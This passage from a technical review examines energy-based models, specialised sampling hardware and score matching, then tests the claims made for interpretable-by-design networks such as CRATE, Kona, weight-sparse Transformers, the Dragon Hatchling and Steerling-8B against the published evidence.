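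All the results for this design come from simulation. The three examples are XOR, an error-correcting code for seven-bit words, and a small Energy Transformer that determines whether eight bits contain an odd number of ones. The Energy Transformer was correct on all 52 strings held out from training, but Bacvanski and colleagues trained it digitally by backpropagation. They estimated settling times of tens to hundreds of nanoseconds from the specifications of existing amplifiers. Generating text would also require a digital controller to program a new set of resistors for each token.

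Probabilistic computers are further along. Their basic unit, the p-bit, switches randomly between two values with a probability that depends on its neighbours, like a unit in a Boltzmann machine. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) reports a working machine, built from many linked reprogrammable digital chips, that makes more than a trillion updates per second. The demonstrations were on spin glasses, logic puzzles and a problem of dividing up graphs, so the weights came from the problems and not from learning. They show that fast sampling is possible at a large size, but not that a Boltzmann machine running on this hardware would learn anything useful.

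Extropic, which sells such chips, makes the boldest commercial claim. Its *Z1T* (2026) describes Transformer-like models for the company's Z1 chip and says they are more than 100 times as energy-efficient there as on a GPU. Extropic trained the models and published the weights of one of the larger ones. But the energy comparison rests on the company's own estimates, and it calls the work preliminary.

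The models also differ greatly from a Boltzmann machine. When its inputs are held fixed, a p-bit with values of +1 and −1 has an average of tanh(h/T), where h is its weighted input and T is the temperature. This is the smooth response of a standard artificial neuron. Extropic uses these averages as the outputs instead of individual samples, so the chip in effect does part of the arithmetic of a fairly conventional network. Each p-bit has only 16 connections, the models use four inputs per output, and separate digital chips handle the operations that don't fit. If the energy savings are real, they will show that random switches can do arithmetic using little energy, which is useful but is little evidence that energy-based models were the better design.

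Extropic similarly promises savings of several orders of magnitude for a "Z1-like chip" in its *Summer 2026 Announcement* (2026). In *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, Shepherd (2026) reports a similar projection from another start-up for an image generator.

### How diffusion models avoided the partition function

Diffusion models scaled on GPUs even though generating one image typically takes hundreds of passes, so needing many steps to make a prediction isn't enough to prevent a design from scaling. Whether training requires running those steps matters more, and training a diffusion model doesn't.

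The method behind this is score matching. The score is the slope of the log probability, which equals the negative slope of the energy. The partition function is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the slope. Pham covers both score matching and contrastive divergence, the shortcut for Boltzmann machines, as ways to train energy-based models.

Nobody knows the true slope of the energy for real images, but a model can learn it by predicting the noise added to them, a method called denoising score matching. Write the noisy image as y = x + σε, where x is the training image and σε is the noise. Several images could have produced the same y, so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of ε over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is given y. Differentiating the probability of y shows that this average, divided by σ, equals the slope of the energy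 at y.

In the earlier example of two one-pixel images with values −1 and +1, with σ = 1, a noisy value of 0.5 came from +1 with probability 0.73 (noise of −0.5) or from −1 with probability 0.27 (noise of 1.5), so the average noise is 0.038. The exact energy is ½y² − ln cosh y plus a constant, and its slope at y = 0.5 is also 0.038.

Training a diffusion model takes only one noise level, one forward pass and one backward pass per example. The training target comes directly from the noise that the researchers added, whereas training a Boltzmann machine requires sampling from the model's own distribution to estimate which states it assigns too much probability.

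This approach usually leaves the user without the energy itself. The network outputs one number per pixel and colour. These numbers are the slope of some energy only if, for every two of them, changing the first one's input affects the second as much as changing the second one's input affects the first. The same condition restricted NRGPT's feed-forward network. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 4.7 million such pairs, and nothing in an ordinary network's design makes all of them satisfy the condition. Even when they nearly do, the user gets a slope at each point but no formula for the energy.

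A model can keep the energy by having its network output a single number and computing the slope from it, but this adds a backward pass to every generation step. *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026) does this with Energy Matching, which uses one fixed energy for most or all of generation instead of a different one for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, training with backpropagation gave an FID of 3.54, and equilibrium propagation gave 3.64. (FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.) Gower simulated the network's settling digitally. The result shows that a model with an explicit energy can generate good small images and that equilibrium propagation can train one, but not that either would work at the size of a commercial image generator.

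### Which explanation fits which design

The hardware explanation fits Boltzmann machines best because they need enormous numbers of random samples, which GPUs produce slowly and specialised machines can now produce quickly. Faster hardware would shorten the sharp slowdown that Bachtis and colleagues found near each phase transition, but would not remove it, because the extra updates would still be needed.

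For NRGPT, the loss of expressive power is a better explanation than slow hardware. With its energy formula, NRGPT made worse predictions than a model of similar size that only shared weights, and a faster chip running the same model would make the same predictions. Hopfield networks trained by equilibrium propagation seem to have both problems. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that simulated physical networks are hard to scale more because of what those networks can express and learn than because of equilibrium propagation, and their success with a feedforward network supports this view.

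Predictive coding lags behind backpropagation mainly because it takes longer to train, so a suitable chip could help. The trained model would still be a feedforward network, no easier to understand than one trained by backpropagation. Attractor Models reached 770 million parameters on GPUs, but by then their first prediction was so close to the resting state that the solver made almost no difference.

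## How do today's claims of interpretable-by-design networks compare?

Several groups now offer networks that they call interpretable by design, meaning that people should be able to understand the trained network without reverse engineering it. Most of these networks have no energy function, but the history of the energy-based ones suggests five tests for them:

1. *Which sense of transparency do the makers claim?* A Hopfield network provably settles, but the proof doesn't reveal what any weight means.
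2. *Did anyone measure the property in the trained model?* The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training relied on fixed points, and the trained model often failed to stay at them.
3. *Does the property hold at a size where the model is competitive?* People can interpret a Boltzmann machine with ten hidden units, but it can't do much.
4. *Do the readable parts carry the computation?* In the largest Attractor Model, switching off the solver made almost no difference.
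5. *Has anyone used the property to predict or correct behaviour better than the same tools allow on an ordinary network?* Protein couplings predicted contacts better than raw correlations did. But the Energy Transformer's energy picked out no more correct Sudokus than average confidence, which needs no energy function.

Academic researchers designed CRATE, and OpenAI trained the weight-sparse Transformers. The other three designs come from companies: Kona from Logical Intelligence, the Dragon Hatchling from Pathway and Steerling-8B from Guide Labs. Their makers promise quite different things:

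| Design | The makers' claim | Closest sense of transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRATE | every layer improves a stated objective | guaranteed dynamics |
| Kona | answers satisfy all the constraints | guaranteed dynamics |
| Weight-sparse Transformers | a small, readable circuit performs each simple task | readable parameters, explained outputs |
| Dragon Hatchling | single connections track single concepts | readable parameters |
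| Steerling-8B | concepts, prompt and training data account for every token | explained outputs |

### Layers derived from an objective

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) derives CRATE, a Transformer-like network for images, from a single objective. If the columns of a matrix Z are the tokens' vectors, the network should maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R is the coding rate, which is high when the vectors spread out in many directions. Rᶜ is the sum of the vectors' coding rates after projection onto each of several small subspaces, defined by the learned matrices U. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. A good representation is therefore spread out overall, compact within each subspace and mostly zeros. Each layer first takes a step that resembles attention and should lower Rᶜ, then a step that makes the vectors sparser.

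The CRATE paper measured the compression and sparsity terms of its objective at every layer of trained networks, using ImageNet photographs, and concluded that deeper models tend to optimise the objective more effectively. The sparsity measure got worse at the last layer, which the paper attributes to the extra layer that produces the classification.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that CRATE's attention step moves in the wrong direction, raising the quantity Rᶜ that it is meant to lower. Rᶜ is a sum of terms of the form ½ ln x, where every x is at least 1, so lowering Rᶜ means lowering the x's. For x near 1, ln x is roughly (x − 1) − ½(x − 1)², but CRATE's derivation keeps only the slope of the second term. At x = 1.5, the slope of ln x is 0.67 and the slope of the two terms together is 0.5, but the slope of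 the second term alone is −0.5. A step meant to decrease x therefore increases it. When Hu and colleagues stacked 12 such attention steps with random weights, Rᶜ rose at every one.

Complete layers, which include both steps, did better. In untrained 12-layer networks, the overall measure improved almost steadily for the first nine layers and then got worse. But training made the measure worse at nearly every layer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress too much, and that training restores information the network needs for its task. The makers' plots compare the layers of one network, whereas this result compares the same layer at different points in training, so the two don't contradict each other. But the result does mean that learning to classify images works against the objective that supposedly explains the layers.

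Hu and colleagues also compared four versions of the attention step. The table gives the percentage of images each version classified correctly:

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As derived | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| Sign reversed, so that it lowers Rᶜ | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| Output matrix learned freely (the published CRATE) | 86.67 | 62.40 |

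Correcting the sign helped, but the most accurate version replaces a matrix from the derivation with a free one, and so loses its guarantee. Ramsauer and colleagues lost theirs the same way when they went from Hopfield networks to standard attention.

The objective still has some use as an aggregate measure for choosing between networks, but it doesn't explain why a network classified a particular photograph as a panda. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks, half at each of two widths. Among the 32 narrower ones, networks with better values of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445, slightly higher than the 0.415 of the best alternative measure. They limit this finding to the CRATE family and to small experiments.

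### An energy model sold on certainty

Logical Intelligence's product page, *Kona 1.0*, has the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability". The company describes Kona as a layer that decides which actions are valid, safe and permissible before other software carries them out. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* adds that Kona can compute an energy for an unfinished chain of reasoning, and so locate the step or constraint that went wrong.

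Kona's published results are about Sudoku. According to Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona proposes a complete grid, computes its energy and uses the slope of that energy to revise the parts that break a rule. In about a week of public testing, it solved 96.2 per cent of hard puzzles, taking 313 milliseconds on average. A group of general language models from late 2025 solved 2 per cent, and the best, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 per cent. Computing cost about $4 for Kona's nearly 13,000 solved puzzles and around $11,000 for the language models' attempts.

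Kona's results are good, but the comparison with language models favours it. The company stopped the language models from running code, because they would otherwise have solved the puzzles by writing a search program. That is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but a customer with a scheduling problem would leave code execution on. A more natural comparison is with other small networks built for puzzles. The energy-based reasoner of Chen and colleagues solved 99.4 per cent of its hard Sudokus with 1.8 million parameters, though on a different set of puzzles. The article doesn't give Kona's size.

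The results also don't support the claim of certainty, since Kona failed on about one puzzle in 26. A hand-written energy that encodes the rules of Sudoku is zero only for a valid grid, but Logical Intelligence says Kona learned the constraints, and a learned energy can be low for a bad answer. Anyone can catch a bad answer in Sudoku, because the rules are complete and easy to check. It would be much harder to notice in a power grid or a chip factory, where nobody has a complete list of rules for what counts as safe.

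Logical Intelligence's other claims are sales talk. On its demonstration page, the company calls the Sudoku solver a glimpse of "a self-aligning system and the road to AGI". Its chief executive, Eve Bodnia, told Space Daily that Kona shows "the first credible signs of AGI". Solving Sudokus is very weak evidence for either statement. Payne (2026) reported in *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning* that the company planned pilots with manufacturing, energy and semiconductor firms, and that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would chair its research board. A pilot could provide evidence about safety if it recorded how often Kona assigned low energy to plans that engineers judged unsafe.

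### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers tried to make the weights themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

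They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform it while the rest was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the readable parts perform the computation, at least for these tasks.

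The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Of the five designs, this is the best result on the fifth test, because the researchers used a circuit to predict a failure they hadn't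 yet seen. Someone who tried long lists on a dense model might have found the same fault, but wouldn't have known why it happened.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The three circuits they analysed by hand looked simple to begin with, and each took a researcher about a day. Even the bracket circuit would be hard to find for someone who didn't know the task, since its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

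*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. The paper also counts the zeros as "trivially interpretable". That is fair, but 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, so counting them makes almost any model of this kind look interpretable, and the result that matters is the one for the nonzero weights.

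Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate the activity of each into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If bridges work on harder tasks, the inefficiency of sparse models will matter less, because nobody will need to deploy them.

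### Connections that change during reading

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, presents a language model as a network of neurons that interact through local connections. A connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together, as in Hebb's proposal. This happens while the model reads, so the connections serve as its working memory. Pathway claims that particular connections strengthen whenever a particular concept comes up. It also claims that the model rivals GPT-2-style Transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than today's commercial ones.

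Connections in Hopfield's network are hard to read because every stored pattern contributes to every weight. Pathway's neurons are mostly inactive, which makes it more plausible that a connection has a single meaning but doesn't guarantee it. If each concept activated one neuron in 20 at random, a given pair of neurons would be active together for only one concept in 400. But a language model needs many concepts, and with 10,000 of them, each connection would still respond to about 25.

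A connection could also track a concept perfectly yet have no effect on the output. To test for an effect, one would hold the connection at its earlier strength while the model reads and check whether the model loses track of only that concept. The fifth test would then compare the result with the same kind of intervention on an ordinary Transformer.

### Predictions routed through concepts

Guide Labs put its readable parts just before the output. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a module that replaces the Transformer's final hidden state with a weighted sum of concept vectors:

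h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ

The vectors Kᵢ represent "known" concepts, such as legal or medical language, which have labels in the training data, while the Uⱼ represent concepts that the model learns without labels. The activations kᵢ and uⱼ lie between 0 and 1. The output layer is linear, so a known concept adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W) to the score of a token whose output vector is W. For example, a concept with kᵢ = 0.5 and Kᵢ·W = 4 adds 2.

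In that design, "every prediction must go through concepts". According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the released model has about 33,000 known concepts and about 100,000 discovered ones, but also a residual that bypasses them and captures whatever is left. The company reports that the concepts supply over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token.

That figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output comes from concepts named in advance. The formula behind it can also overstate the concepts' share, because *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's fuller report, adds up the sizes of the three contributions and ignores their signs. If the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the formula attributes 10/11, or 91 per cent, to the concepts, although they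 cancel out and the residual supplies the whole net score. Guide Labs has better evidence from removing the residual altogether, which had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how well the model performs with the named ones alone.

The discovered concepts get their names after training. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs chooses a label for each concept to fit the tokens it promotes most. Some results are appealing, such as a concept for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. But labeling concepts this way is still reverse engineering, though it is easier than usual. The discovered concepts also score lower on the company's measure of coherence, mostly 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones.

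Even a known concept gets its meaning only from training, which rewarded the model for matching the labels. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes this point about every concept-based model it compares. The architecture guarantees that the contributions add up, but not that a concept called "medical" responds to text about medicine. Guide Labs did test this on the trained model, which detected known concepts in new text well (an AUC of 96.2 per cent, where 50 is guessing).

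In its report, the company also argues that giving each concept its own vector avoids superposition, in which a network packs more directions into a space than the space has dimensions. But Steerling has about 133,000 concept vectors, and a model of its size typically represents each token with about 4,000 numbers, so the vectors must overlap. In one example of the consequences from the report, subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, and the researchers had to add a rule that blocks such increases.

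The exact accounting covers only the last step. To explain why a concept became active, Guide Labs traces it back to the prompt with integrated gradients, a standard method that works on any network. In its launch announcement, Guide Labs also promised to trace every token to its training data. In the later report, it does this by searching for similar passages, and calls the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

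Steerling does best on the third test. It beats two ordinary models from 2023, LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, on average benchmark scores despite using less computation. The concept module makes up about 4 per cent of its parameters, and in the company's scaling experiments the module reduced performance by a small, roughly constant amount.

The one detailed outside test of whether people can use the concepts went badly. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients and asked it which ones needed urgent care. It caught 47 of the 132 urgent cases written by physicians. They then changed the 20 known concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Making the same change to random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Unexpectedly,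 the best setting turned the emergency concepts off, which suggests that the intervention mostly scrambled the answers.

The test put Steerling at a disadvantage because it is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also set the concept activations directly, whereas the August report recommends adding a concept's vector to the hidden state in many earlier layers, which may work better. But people already steer ordinary Transformers this way, so any advantage for Steerling would have to come from having the vector ready-made instead of estimating it.

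### The case for reverse engineering

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and study it afterwards, which doesn't reduce performance and works on models that people already use. Basu and colleagues tried this too, on Qwen 2.5 7B, and did better than with Steerling. Adding one direction to its hidden state corrected 19 of 79 missed emergencies and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. The comparison favours Qwen, which was trained to follow instructions, and the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they then tried to correct. Even so, 76 per cent of the misses remained. With a sparse autoencoder, another popular tool, they found 3,695 features associated with emergencies, but amplifying the top 20 changed no answers. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's hidden states contain much more information than its answers reflect, because a simple classifier could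 use them to separate urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly (a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing). That score probably overstates how much information about urgency they contain. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would score about 0.83. In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole programme, arguing that large networks are complex systems that nobody can reduce to a short account of their parts. They would rather study them from the top down. If they are right, sparse models will have the same problem, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".
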